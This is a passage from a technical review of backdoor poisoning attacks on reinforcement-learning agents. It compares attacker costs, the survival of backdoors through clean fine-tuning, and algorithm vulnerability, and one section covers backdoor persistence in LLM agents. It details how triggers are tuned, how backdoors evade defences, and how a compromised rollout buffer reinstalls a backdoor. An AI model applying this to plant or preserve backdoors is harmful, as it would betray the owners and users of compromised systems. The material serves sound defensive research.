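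BadRL also requires the attacker to train a separate Q-network beforehand, and Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker can do this in a simulator of the clean task for as long as they like. Over 80 million training steps, a poisoning rate of 0.003% instead of 0.025% would mean 17,600 fewer poisoned steps. If the Q-network took 10 million steps to train, the attacker would run those 10 million steps in the simulator to avoid poisoning 17,600 of the victim's. This may still be worthwhile, because the victim cannot see the simulator training. But the attacker needs a copy of the task, which Rathbun and colleagues consider unlikely to be available when the task is proprietary.

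BadRL's low poisoning rate also depends on the victim's network. The attacker tunes the trigger so that the network's gradients (the directions in which training would change its weights) are similar for clean and triggered observations. Ordinary training then helps maintain the backdoor, so the attacker needs to poison fewer steps. Cui and colleagues call the attack "black-box" because the attacker does not know the victim's learning algorithm. But Rathbun and colleagues point out that this tuning requires access to the gradients of the victim's policy, and an attacker who can read those already has deep access to the training system.

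Computing time is usually a smaller obstacle. Rathbun and colleagues report that many of their SleeperNets experiments finished within a few hours on an ordinary processor. Q-Incept takes more computation because the attacker trains a second network, a DQN, alongside the victim's. In the Daze experiments, the attacker updated this DQN every 50 steps, or about 300,000 times over 15 million steps of Q\*bert.

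Published poisoning rates also leave out the training runs researchers needed to find them. For SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues chose budgets near the point below which all three attacks became much less successful. They also tried six reward settings with three seeds each, which adds up to 18 training runs per task. A real attacker may have only one chance at the victim's training, and would have to tune the attack beforehand on a copy of the task or guess and accept a higher rate to be safe. The curve for Highway Merge is so steep that a guess two or three times too low could make the attack fail completely.

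### A ranking that reverses

Q\*bert shows how much the omitted costs matter. SleeperNets and Q-Incept both reached an ASR of 100% there, with "move right" as the target action. SleeperNets had a poisoning budget of 0.03%, while the lowest rate for Q-Incept in its main results was 0.1%. Over 15 million steps, that is at most 4,500 poisoned steps for SleeperNets and 15,000 for Q-Incept. Judged by the published poisoning rates, SleeperNets costs less than a third as much.

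The comparison changes if reward size also counts as a cost, because unrestricted SleeperNets uses rewards far outside the game's range. The results at 0.1% and 0.3% come from the Q-Incept paper, in which Rathbun and colleagues kept altered rewards within the range seen in clean play.

| Poisoning level | Rewards | SleeperNets, ASR | Q-Incept, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (budget) | Unrestricted | 100% | Not reported |
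| 0.1% | Within the clean range | 20.0% ± 4.4% | 100% |
| 0.3% | Within the clean range | 55.6% ± 39.3% | 100% |

Under this restriction, SleeperNets fails on average even at ten times its original poisoning rate, so an attacker who has to keep rewards in range would choose Q-Incept. The first row comes from a separate experiment with three seeds instead of five, but the gap at 0.1% is far too wide for that to explain. How much more poisoning Q-Incept needs is less certain, since it might also have worked at 0.03%.

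Counting access and computing time would again favour SleeperNets because, unlike SleeperNets, Q-Incept requires the attacker to rewrite recorded actions and maintain a second network throughout training. SleeperNets remains the less demanding attack if the victim neither clips nor checks rewards.

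## Whether a backdoor survives further clean training

A low poisoning rate is of little use to an attacker if the backdoor fades once poisoning stops. Owners may keep training an agent after they obtain it, for instance to adapt it to a changed task, and the attacker may have no access to that training.

Further clean training could overwrite the backdoor, because every update changes weights that the backdoor also uses. But the backdoor could also persist, because clean data contain no trigger, so the agent never loses reward for responding to one.

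### How one network allows both

Suppose the observation in a control task includes one extra number, which is 0 normally and 1 when the trigger is present. An ordinary gradient update changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so training on clean data, where the extra input is always 0, leaves that input's weights unchanged. But clean training keeps changing the later weights that carry the trigger's signal, because the agent also uses them for normal play, so the trigger may eventually stop producing the target action.

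In an Atari agent, the overlap usually starts in the first layers, which slide the same small filters over the whole screen. A filter that responds to a grey square in the corner therefore also processes the ball and the bricks.

For a small clean update, the effect on the backdoor is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid\delta(s))\approx-\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid\delta(s))\cdot g_{\text{clean}},$$

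where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $g_{\text{clean}}$ for the gradient of the training loss on clean data. If the dot product is zero, the update barely affects the backdoor. A positive value weakens the backdoor, and a negative value strengthens it without any poisoned data.

The plasticity study by Ma and colleagues gives indirect evidence both for and against a backdoor surviving further clean training. They compared the gradients for 64 observations, one of which carried the trigger, and found that the triggered observation's gradient was nearly at right angles to the others. This favours persistence, although it comes from a single example that they describe as typical. They also found that a few unusually large weights carry the backdoor, which they think makes it more fragile than normal play. The sharp loss landscape of backdoored agents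 also suggests fragility, since a small change in the weights can then have a large effect.

BadRL's tuned trigger relies on clean and triggered inputs producing similar gradients, so that ordinary training maintains the backdoor. If Cui and colleagues are right about this, how fast an agent forgets the backdoor depends partly on the trigger. However, the attacker tunes the trigger to the network's weights at the time, and the gradients may no longer match after millions of further training steps.

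Similar gradients do not always help the attacker. In the plasticity study, a training method called spectral normalisation nearly aligned the clean and triggered gradients, but it lowered attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 11.8% when the attacker started from an already trained agent. Ma and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is harder to keep stable when it shares pathways with normal play and those pathways are changing.

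### Poisoning that stops partway through training

Kiourti and colleagues trained TrojDRL agents on Breakout with 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million and varied when the poisoning took place. The attack failed when they poisoned the first 20,000 states, 20,000 in the middle or the last 20,000. It succeeded when they spread the same number evenly throughout training.

Forgetting could explain why the backdoor failed when the poisoning came at the start of training, with nearly 80 million clean states after it, or in the middle. When the poisoning came at the end, no clean training followed that could have made the agent forget, so it never learned a working backdoor. The same may be true of the other two runs. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that poisoning at the wrong stage can prevent the attacker from installing the backdoor.

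Poisoning states in one continuous block may fail because the agent has no clean states to compare with the poisoned ones. If each update used 160 states, 20,000 poisoned states in a row would fill 125 updates, and the agent could learn to move right whether or not the square is present. With even spacing, the poisoned states would fall into 20,000 separate updates, each with 159 clean states.

To tell whether an agent forgot the backdoor or never learned it, we would need the ASR at the moment the poisoning stopped, but Kiourti and colleagues plot scores instead. After the first 20,000 states, an agent is only 0.025% of the way through training and can hardly play, so its score would be low with or without the trigger.

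The successful run shows some persistence, since the backdoor had to last through gaps of 3,999 clean states. SleeperNets provides indirect evidence of much longer survival. Because its attacker pauses while ASR is 100%, the attack used only about a thirtieth of its poisoning budget on Breakout. If the attacker poisoned at the full rate whenever active, they were active for only about a thirtieth of training, and the backdoor kept working while the agent trained on clean data for the rest. But the attacker would have resumed poisoning as soon as ASR dropped, so this does not show how long the backdoor would have lasted without further poisoning.

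### Fine-tuning a finished agent on clean episodes

The most direct test is to continue training a backdoored agent on clean episodes. In their 2019 preprint, Kiourti and colleagues doubted that a defender could easily retrain such an agent, because reinforcement learning would return it to an environment that might contain the trigger, and supervised training requires the correct action for each state, which the defender does not have. A trustworthy simulator would solve the first problem. A defender could also use supervised training if they had a clean agent to imitate, but they would then have little need for the backdoored one.

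Wang and colleagues, who designed the BackdooRL attack, proposed a defence against it based on fine-tuning. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) compares this with its own defence, which first searches for the opponent's moves that activate the backdoor. The search-based defence gave better results, but it had information about the trigger that clean episodes lack. Its advantage does not measure how much of the backdoor was removed by fine-tuning.

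Two other papers offer more general evidence that backdoors persist. Ma and colleagues explored two defences against UNIDOOR and concluded that the instability of reinforcement learning makes conventional defences ineffective. Li and colleagues report that TooBadRL's optimised triggers resist common detection and elimination methods. These results may be weak evidence about clean training itself, because a defence can fail for other reasons, such as damaging normal play before it removes the backdoor.

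*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a defence that, when it detects a trigger, plans ahead and replaces the agent's action with a better one. This may protect the owner, but it leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the backdoor remains and would work again if the owner switched the defence off.

The closest Atari evidence comes from *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, in which Vyas and colleagues tested SHINE and BIRD, two defences that involve retraining or fine-tuning. The table gives the average returns after each defence.

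| Game | TrojDRL after SHINE | TrojDRL after BIRD | InfrectroRL after SHINE | InfrectroRL after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.0 | −20.4 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330.0 | 275.0 | 5.0 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 545.0 | 548.0 | 190.0 | 263.5 |

Pong is the clearest case, because TrojDRL's ASR was 98.9% before the defences and the defended agents won almost perfectly. On Breakout and Space Invaders, TrojDRL's initial ASR was only about 27%, so the defences had much less to remove. The Pong result shows that a defender can remove a backdoor from a finished agent. It doesn't show that clean episodes alone would remove it, because both defences also try to identify the trigger.

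InfrectroRL's design may explain why it is harder to remove. The attacker edits the weights of a trained agent to create a chain of neurons, one in each layer, that stays off unless the trigger appears. In the type of network the paper uses, a neuron that is off passes nothing on, and ordinary gradient updates do not change its connections. Clean fine-tuning could therefore leave the chain intact. Some plasticity interventions change idle neurons regardless of the data, so they might still break it.

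### Planting a backdoor in a finished agent

In the plasticity study's "post-training" setting, the attacker starts from a finished clean agent. The study measures how well the attacker can add a backdoor while poisoning is still under way, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor survives later clean training.

The study covers 14,664 cases, 9,024 with one intervention or none and 5,640 with combinations. The tasks include classic control tasks such as CartPole, two physics tasks (Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker) and three robotic tasks (Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah). Ma and colleagues conclude that only one of the seven interventions, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), makes backdoors more dangerous. At each update, SAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the training loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This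 steers training towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss.

The table shows the average ASR across the four attacks for some of the settings.

| Starting point and intervention | Classic control | Physics control | Robotic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent, none | 69.8% | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| New agent, SAM | 69.7% | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Finished agent, none | 73.6% | 23.4% | 17.8% |
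| Finished agent, weight clipping | 60.4% | 27.6% | 9.6% |
| Finished agent, layer normalisation | 72.9% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Finished agent, SAM | 68.4% | 29.5% | 32.6% |

(Another table in the study gives 56.8% instead of 60.8% for new agents on physics tasks without interventions, so the small change under SAM there could be a fall or a rise.)

Outside classic control, backdoors were much harder to add to finished agents. Ma and colleagues explain that a new agent learns normal play and the backdoor together, whereas a finished agent's weights are already fitted to the task, so adding a backdoor can destroy what it has learned. On Hopper, with at most 0.4% of training steps poisoned, TrojDRL reached an ASR of 78.5% in finished agents, but their clean performance fell to 2.3%, on a scale where 0% is a random agent and 100% is the target level. This shows that later training can overwrite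 earlier learning in a shared network, although here the agent lost its normal skill and kept the backdoor.

With SAM, average ASR on the robotic tasks rose from 17.8% to 32.6%, and clean performance rose from 0.745 to 0.814. About three quarters of the increase in ASR came from TrojDRL, whose ASR rose from 34.4% to 77.8%. SleeperNets' ASR fell slightly, from 9.9% to 8.2%. In classic control, SAM lowered average ASR, so its effect depends on both the attack and the task.

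Weight clipping, which caps the size of every weight, raised average ASR on the physics tasks, so the conclusion that all the other interventions weaken backdoors is also too broad. In a follow-up test with TrojDRL on those tasks, ASR ranged from 23.8% to 31.1% across the five clipping levels, above the baseline of 18.4%. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe this as stable mitigation. Clean performance fell from 100% to between 83% and 91%.

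Combining SAM with weight clipping and spectral normalisation strengthened the attacks further, with average ASR on the robotic tasks reaching 41.8% and clean performance reaching 91.5%. Ma and colleagues suggest that clipping frees up weights, spectral normalisation spreads the backdoor over more pathways, and SAM keeps the result stable.

They also offer a proof that SAM increases the influence of a poisoned example along the "backdoor direction" in the network's weights by a factor of

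$$1+\frac{\rho\,\lambda_b\,\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of SAM's preliminary shift, $\lambda_b$ is the curvature of the loss in the backdoor direction, $g$ is the gradient for the whole batch, and $r$ is the part of $g$ perpendicular to the backdoor direction. The proof assumes that all poisoned examples push the weights in one direction and that the loss curves upwards along it. Clean fine-tuning has no poisoned examples for SAM to amplify, so the proof does not predict how long a backdoor will last.

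The findings suggest two experiments on survival. One would test whether a backdoor planted with SAM withstands clean fine-tuning better than one planted without it, as it should if SAM leaves the backdoor in a flat region. The other would test whether weight clipping works better once the poisoning has stopped. Ma and colleagues think clipping has little effect on new agents partly because the network quickly relearns the backdoor after each clip. It would be much less likely to do so without poisoned data.

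### Retraining with a compromised component

Vyas and colleagues accept that retraining from scratch removes a backdoor stored only in the weights, because it replaces every weight. Their TrojanentRL attack puts malicious code into the rollout buffer, which stores the agent's recent experience until the next update. If the owner keeps the same buffer, the code poisons the retrained agent too.

The abstract of *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes this as a backdoor that "survives full model retraining". That description is reasonable if it refers to the malicious code. The original network's backdoor disappears with its weights, and retraining with the compromised buffer creates a new one. Retraining is clean only if the owner also replaces the buffer with a clean one, which prevents the new backdoor.

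Vyas and colleagues base the claim on the attack's design, in which any agent trained with the compromised buffer inherits the backdoor. Their comparison across six Atari games measures how well the attack works, but doesn't track how an agent changes between rounds of training. TrojanentRL had an ASR of at least 96.7% on Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23% to 31% on Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. Breakout has four actions. If a normal agent took the target action 25% of the time, TrojanentRL's 29.9% ASR there would be a corrected ASR of only about 7%. The trigger still reduced the agent's return by 41%, so the attack did harm, but retraining might reproduce little control over which action the agent takes.

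### A retention curve

To measure forgetting, researchers could plot how much of the original backdoor remains after $n$ clean training steps:

$$R(n)=\frac{(\text{ASR}_n-b_n)/(1-b_n)}{(\text{ASR}_0-b_0)/(1-b_0)}.$$

$\text{ASR}_0$ is the attack success rate when clean training begins, and $\text{ASR}_n$ is the rate after $n$ steps. As before, $b$ is how often a normal agent takes the target action on the same triggered observations. The normal agent should receive the same additional training, because $b$ may change as well.

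The following numbers are invented for illustration. They assume a Breakout agent and a constant $b$ of 25%.

| Clean steps | ASR | Corrected ASR | Retention, $R(n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 million | 61% | 48% | 50% |
| 5 million | 28% | 4% | 4% |

After 5 million steps, the backdoor is almost gone. Dividing the raw rates would give 28/97, or 29%, which overstates how much of it remains.

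The attack-success curve should be reported with clean return, since fine-tuning that ruins the agent's performance would also remove the backdoor. If a finished agent continues training on the same game with a very low learning rate, its weights may hardly change, and a flat curve would be weak evidence that the backdoor persists. Fine-tuning on a changed version of the game would be a harder test.

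None of the Atari or control results above includes the numbers needed to plot such a curve. Kiourti and colleagues do not report the ASR at the point when poisoning stopped, and the plasticity study measures backdoors while the attacker is still adding them. The comparisons of defences combine clean training with attempts to find the trigger.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) follows backdoors in language-model agents through two stages of clean training, first on 5,000 recorded solutions to software tasks and then with reinforcement learning. In one setting, an ordinary backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion after the first stage. After 150 reinforcement-learning steps, the rates were 44% and 55%. During this second stage, the larger model never showed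 the backdoor behaviour on 100 matching inputs without the trigger. If a normal model's rate on triggered inputs is also close to zero, these figures roughly equal retention, the share of the backdoor's original effect that remains.

Each result comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the rise from 40% to 44% could easily be chance. With the trigger in a different position, the larger model's ASR rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning, which is less likely to be chance. A backdoor can therefore recover during later training, and a single measurement after fine-tuning could underestimate it. An attack designed to persist ended with an ASR of 81% in one model and 74% in the other. The attacker's clean practice data overlapped with the developer's, which may have helped.

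These percentages do not transfer to Atari or MuJoCo agents, which have far smaller networks and learn without recorded solutions. But the same kind of experiment would take little compute on those agents. Kiourti and colleagues reported that a training run typically took 2.4 hours on their machine. At that speed, training a finished Breakout agent on another 8 million clean states, a tenth of its original training, would take about 15 minutes.

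## DQN, A2C and PPO compared

Someone who publishes a malicious simulator doesn't know which learning algorithm its users will choose. Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on PPO, TD3 and DQN agents and concluded that the attack still works without this knowledge. Ma and colleagues call UNIDOOR "algorithm-agnostic", and Li and colleagues make a similar claim for TooBadRL.

Such claims are compatible with large differences between algorithms, because an attack can beat its rivals under every algorithm and still succeed far more often under one than another. Ma and colleagues, for example, report that UNIDOOR beats rival attacks on a combined score for ASR and clean performance by at least 13.7% on PPO agents, 57.8% on DDPG agents and 27.0% on MADDPG agents. DDPG is the predecessor of TD3, and MADDPG is a version for several agents.

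### How often the agent learns from one poisoned step

Suppose a DQN agent's replay buffer holds $N$ steps, and the agent samples $B$ of them at random for an update after every $F$ steps of play. A poisoned step stays in the buffer for $N/F$ updates and has a chance of $B/N$ of being in each, so the expected number of uses is

$$\frac{N}{F}\times\frac{B}{N}=\frac{B}{F}.$$

If DQN samples its replay buffer uniformly, it uses each stored transition $B/F$ times on average, where $B$ is the batch size and $F$ is the number of steps between updates. The size of the buffer doesn't affect this average. Common Atari settings are $B=32$ and $F=4$, which give eight uses. A2C learns from each batch once. PPO often makes four passes over a batch, as in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a study of attacks on a camera-guided robot.

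| Algorithm | Expected uses of one poisoned step | Expected uses of 20,000 poisoned steps |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 | 160,000 |
| PPO | 4 | 80,000 |
| A2C | 1 | 20,000 |

DQN reuses clean steps as often as poisoned ones, so poisoned steps make up the same share of what each algorithm learns from. Its reuse of steps therefore doesn't show that it learns a backdoor eight times as easily as A2C. More reuse could help the agent learn the backdoor from fewer poisoned steps, but it could equally strengthen the normal behavior that the backdoor has to override.

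The timing also differs, because PPO uses each step four times in quick succession, while DQN spreads its eight uses over the next million steps if the buffer holds a million. If an attacker poisoned 0.3% of steps and then stopped, DQN's buffer would still contain about 3,000 poisoned steps, and the agent would use each of them another four times on average before new data replaced them. Supposedly clean training would therefore include about 12,000 more uses of poisoned steps, unless the owner emptied the buffer.

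Forgetting is easier to measure in PPO than in DQN because PPO does not keep old poisoned steps, which could sustain a backdoor during further training. Ma and colleagues trained PPO agents with a UNIDOOR backdoor for 1 million more steps on Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and 5 million more on Pendulum. ASR fell gradually, but this fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor completely.

### Limits on updates, altered rewards and exploration

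PPO also limits how much it learns from a step in each batch. For each step it maximises

$$\min\big(w_tA_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(w_t,1-c,1+c)\,A_t\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $A_t$ is the estimated advantage, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data and $c$ is often 0.2. If the agent takes the target action and earns the attacker's reward, that step stops pushing the action's probability up once it has risen by 20%. At 20% per batch, going from a probability of 1% to 90% takes about 25 batches. (Other steps can push it further, so this is not a strict limit.) An Atari run of 15 million steps has over 14,000 batches of 1,024 steps, so clipping should be a serious obstacle only when poisoned steps are extremely rare.

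The ratio $w_t$ could matter more when the attacker rewrites recorded actions. Suppose the agent chose "move left" with a probability of 90%, and the attacker changes the record to "move right", which has a probability of 1%. If the attacker forgets to change the recorded probability too, $w_t$ is 0.01/0.90, and the agent learns from the step only about one-ninetieth as strongly as it should. DQN does not use this probability, and A2C can recalculate it from the current policy. The attack could therefore fail on PPO because of this coding error.

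Many PPO implementations also normalise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. If 255 steps in a batch of 256 have advantages with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned step has an advantage of 40, normalisation reduces the poisoned advantage to 14.8 and shrinks the clean ones to 37% of their size. A single step's normalised advantage in a batch of this size can't exceed 16, however large the altered reward. Beyond some point, a bigger reward therefore hardly strengthens the backdoor but keeps weakening what the agent learns about its normal task. Standard DQN doesn't normalise this way, so a large altered reward directly raises or lowers the value it learns.

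Reward clipping also limits the attacker, but it varies more between experiments than between algorithms, because Atari code commonly clips rewards to between −1 and 1 for both DQN and PPO. Its effect depends on whether clipping comes before or after the attack. If a tampered game returns a reward of +5, the owner's code cuts it to +1, but an outer-loop attacker who edits the record after clipping can leave the +5 in place. Older attacks lost most of their success on some games when altered rewards had to stay within the normal range, so readers comparing two papers that clip at different points could easily mistake the effect of clipping for an effect of the algorithm.

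Exploration determines how often the agent tries the target action and sees its reward. PPO and A2C sample actions from the policy's probabilities, usually with a small bonus for keeping the policy uncertain. DQN explores by choosing actions at random, typically on only 1% of steps after the first tenth of training. In Breakout, which has four actions, it therefore tries any given action at random on 0.25% of steps. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% over 15 million steps, the last nine tenths of training contain about 40,500 triggered observations, and the agent randomly tries the target action on only about 100 of them.

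An attack that overrides actions avoids this problem. Penalizing the agent for not taking the target action also helps, because that action can end up with the highest estimate by being the only one the agent has not yet seen penalized.

All of these mechanisms are hypotheses about backdoors. The studies below compare whole algorithms, and none varies the number of passes, the normalisation or the exploration rate on its own to measure its effect on ASR.

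### Daze on DQN agents

Rathbun and colleagues ran Daze on DQN agents in two of the Atari games they had used to test PPO, with the same code library and the same daze factor of 8. They call the DQN results preliminary. The table combines both sets of results, with standard deviations over five seeds. The PPO results cover only the lower poisoning rate.

| Game and algorithm | ASR at 0.3% | ASR at 1% | Clean return at 0.3% | Normal agent's return |
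|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert, PPO | 99.3% ± 0.2% | – | 18,052 ± 883 | 17,322 ± 1,773 |
| Q\*bert, DQN | 96.5% ± 2.3% | 95.0% ± 3.0% | 13,529 ± 1,498 | 13,574 ± 910 |
| Breakout, PPO | 97.6% ± 0.1% | – | 465.6 ± 31.1 | 476.5 ± 9.4 |
| Breakout, DQN | 74.1% ± 17.1% | 90.1% ± 6.6% | 333.7 ± 89.9 | 348.8 ± 47.8 |

The success rate on DQN is above 90% for Q\*bert at both rates, but for Breakout only at 1%. The paper's text omits this exception and gives the success rate as above 90% in both games.

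At a 0.3% poisoning rate, the gap between PPO and DQN on Breakout is 23.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 45 points if the deviations are between seeds. On Q\*bert the gap is 2.8 points and is not quite statistically significant. Unlike most others, these comparisons hold the game, the attack and the nominal poisoning rate fixed, but the DQN table does not list the target actions.

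DQN's weaker result fits poorly with the explanation Rathbun and colleagues give for Daze's near-perfect scores on TD3. They suggest that TD3 learns the backdoor better because it replays old data and bootstraps, meaning it estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate for the next state. Once the agent has learned that the random phase is bad, any action leading into it loses value at once. DQN also replays and bootstraps, so it should learn the backdoor easily too. PPO's scores of close to 100% on both games left DQN little room to do better, but the explanation does not account for DQN doing worse.

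Another possibility is that the penalty for ignoring the trigger depends on how well the agent plays. On Half Cheetah, normal TD3 agents averaged a return of 14,352 and normal PPO agents 1,736, or about 14 and 1.7 points per step over a 1,000-step episode. If random actions earn roughly nothing, the TD3 agent loses about 230 points from the maximum penalty of 16 random steps, and the PPO agent loses about 28. This difference could explain TD3's lead even if replay played no part. It probably explains less of the Breakout result, where normal DQN agents still scored about three quarters as much as PPO agents.

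The Q\*bert result also counts against the random-exploration hypothesis. Q\*bert has six actions, so a DQN agent tries each one at random less often than in Breakout, yet it learned the backdoor more reliably in Q\*bert.

### PPO, TRPO and A2C in TooBadRL

Li and colleagues provide the largest comparison that includes both PPO and A2C. They also tested TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, which limits how far the policy moves on average in each update. The table shows ASR followed by clean performance for their own attack, averaged over ten seeds. Clean performance is scaled between the worst and best returns observed on each task. The last row averages the nine tasks.

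| Task | PPO | TRPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100.0% / 100.0% | 86.5% / 98.2% | 74.3% / 84.2% |
| Acrobot | 94.8% / 94.4% | 83.7% / 95.8% | 70.8% / 80.9% |
| MountainCar | 100.0% / 79.1% | 88.4% / 80.9% | 71.8% / 62.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 94.8% / 89.4% | 69.4% / 90.3% | 57.9% / 60.7% |
| Lunar Lander | 86.6% / 94.5% | 71.7% / 95.7% | 53.7% / 70.7% |
| Pendulum | 89.9% / 93.7% | 73.7% / 93.2% | 65.3% / 70.3% |
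| Hopper | 98.3% / 94.1% | 78.3% / 95.7% | 59.3% / 65.2% |
| Reacher | 91.8% / 86.4% | 78.2% / 87.4% | 56.3% / 70.3% |
| Half Cheetah | 89.4% / 82.4% | 76.4% / 80.2% | 53.8% / 57.4% |
| Average | 94.0% / 90.4% | 78.5% / 90.8% | 62.6% / 69.2% |

The average gap of 31 points in ASR between PPO and A2C is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' description of these results as remarkably consistent across algorithms. They also tested five earlier attacks. PPO had the highest ASR in all 54 combinations of attack and task, and A2C had the lowest in 53. TrojDRL, for instance, averaged 77% on PPO, 60% on TRPO and 45% on A2C.

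A2C's low scores may not reflect resistance to backdoors, because its agents also did much worse at their normal tasks. A2C may have learned less of everything by the end of training, which would be unsurprising for an algorithm that uses each batch once, or the attack may have damaged it more. The table has no clean A2C agents to help distinguish these explanations. The TRPO results are more informative, because its agents matched PPO's clean performance but responded to the trigger less often.

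TooBadRL tunes the trigger to the victim's policy and adjusts how often it poisons based on how the attack is going, so two algorithms can face different triggers and poisoning rates. TrojDRL fixes its trigger in advance, so its three averages are a somewhat fairer comparison.

The published table also contains errors. On Lunar Lander with A2C, it gives TrojDRL a clean performance of 0.703, an ASR of 0.038 and a combined score of 0.209, but the harmonic mean of the first two numbers is 0.072. Averaging over seeds cannot explain the discrepancy, because an average of harmonic means is never higher than the harmonic mean of the averages. For TooBadRL on Half Cheetah, the three algorithms' ASRs average 73%, but the table lists 83%. The gap between PPO and A2C is large and consistent enough that a few wrong entries would not remove it, but it would be unwise to rely on its exact size.

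### The same algorithms in a different order

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* compares PPO with TRPO on a small wheeled robot, using the same network, poisoning budget and training procedure for both. With 5% of training steps poisoned, ASR on PPO was 21.3% for SleeperNets, 34.5% for TrojDRL, 57.0% for BadRL and 83.5% for DGBA, the paper's own attack. ASR was generally lower on TRPO, but DGBA still had the highest.

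This agrees with Li and colleagues' results. The paper attributes the difference to TRPO's robustness to perturbations, which seems doubtful if it refers to TRPO's limit on policy changes. That limit applies to the average KL divergence over the batch, a measure of how much two policies differ that is zero when they are identical. The limit is often about 0.01. If six steps in a batch of 2,048 carry the trigger, raising the probability of a discrete target action from 1% to 90% on all six, with no change elsewhere, adds only about 0.0065 to the average. In principle, TRPO could therefore install the backdoor in a single update. A more likely cause may be that TRPO usually takes one policy step per batch, whereas PPO takes many.

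In the UNIDOOR results, which of two algorithms has the higher ASR can depend on the attack. Most of the results don't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the task, since Ma and colleagues used PPO on nine tasks and DDPG and MADDPG on two others. But DDPG and MADDPG can be compared with each other, because both were used on the same two tasks, in which several agents chase or evade one another. The table gives ASR for a single backdoor over three seeds. For the four older attacks, Ma and colleagues kept only the rule for altering rewards. IDT turns a negative reward positive when the agent takes the target action, and TW adds 10 points.

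| Attack | Predator-prey, DDPG | Predator-prey, MADDPG | WorldCom, DDPG | WorldCom, MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 16.8% |
| IDT | 4.4% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| BadRL | 1.5% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| TW | 20.5% | 25.9% | 23.6% | 41.3% |
| UNIDOOR | 78.2% | 62.3% | 97.6% | 65.4% |

Each of the older reward rules did better on MADDPG in both tasks, while UNIDOOR did better on DDPG in both. But when Ma and colleagues planted several backdoors at once, UNIDOOR did better on MADDPG in WorldCom, with 50.0% against 4.9% on DDPG. Three seeds are too few to trust every one of these differences, but the results suggest that testing one attack is not enough to call an algorithm vulnerable.

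### Whether any ranking holds

The evidence suggests that attackers can backdoor DQN, A2C and PPO, but it does not support ranking the three. PPO learned backdoors more reliably than A2C in Li and colleagues' control tasks, and more reliably than DQN under one attack on two Atari games. However, PPO also did better in normal play in both comparisons, and none of these studies tested DQN and A2C side by side.

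Comparisons across papers are even harder to interpret. In Breakout, TrojDRL's original agents, trained with a parallel advantage actor-critic close to A2C, had an ASR of at least 99%, while Daze's DQN agents had 74%. The algorithm may not explain the difference, because the actor-critic agents trained for 80 million steps instead of 15 million and faced a different attack, which could alter rewards. When Rathbun and colleagues ran the weak version of TrojDRL on PPO agents for the SleeperNets paper, with a similar poisoning rate, ASR on Breakout was 99.8%. Changing from actor-critic to PPO therefore seems to have made no visible difference to TrojDRL on that game, whereas Li and colleagues found a gap of more than 30 points in their control tasks. Q-Incept's results don't help compare the algorithms, because its victims all used PPO and only the attacker used a DQN.

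### A crossed experiment

Researchers would have to run every attack on every algorithm in every game to isolate the algorithm's effect. The trigger, target action, number of poisoned steps and point at which the code clips rewards would stay the same. The attacks should include one that alters rewards during play, one that edits finished episodes and one that leaves rewards alone, such as Daze. Attacks that tune their trigger or poisoning rate to the victim would need versions that keep these settings fixed.

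Training length is harder to hold constant because agents trained with one algorithm may play much better than those trained with another after the same number of steps. Researchers should therefore also compare agents with equal clean returns. They should train normal agents with each algorithm to measure how often they take the target action without a backdoor, and define ASR the same way for all three algorithms. Since DQN agents act greedily, PPO and A2C agents should do the same during testing.

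The order reversal in UNIDOOR's results is the reason to include several attacks. For attacks $X$ and $Y$, the quantity to estimate is

$$I=(\text{ASR}_{\text{PPO},X}-\text{ASR}_{\text{DQN},X})-(\text{ASR}_{\text{PPO},Y}-\text{ASR}_{\text{DQN},Y}).$$

If $I$ is close to zero for every pair of attacks, we can speak of an algorithm's own vulnerability. The same calculation for DDPG and MADDPG on WorldCom, with UNIDOOR as $X$ and TW as $Y$, gives 32.2 − (−17.7), or about 50 points.

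Five seeds would be too few on a game like Breakout. If DQN agents again varied by 17 points and PPO agents hardly at all, an experiment would need about 25 seeds per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

A smaller experiment could test the effect of reuse directly. With a single pass over the whole batch, $w_t$ equals 1 and clipping has no effect, so PPO computes the same update as A2C if the other settings match. Researchers could raise the number of passes from one to four in the same program and measure how ASR and clean return change. For DQN, updating every 32 steps instead of every 4 would reduce the expected uses of a poisoned step from eight to one.

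## Why the same attack scores differently in different papers

Several later papers rerun TrojDRL as a baseline, and its scores on Breakout differ. In Kiourti et al.'s original experiments, agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. BadRL (Cui et al.) reports 26.78% for the same attack, while SleeperNets (Rathbun et al.) reports 98.5% or 99.8%, depending on the size of the altered rewards.

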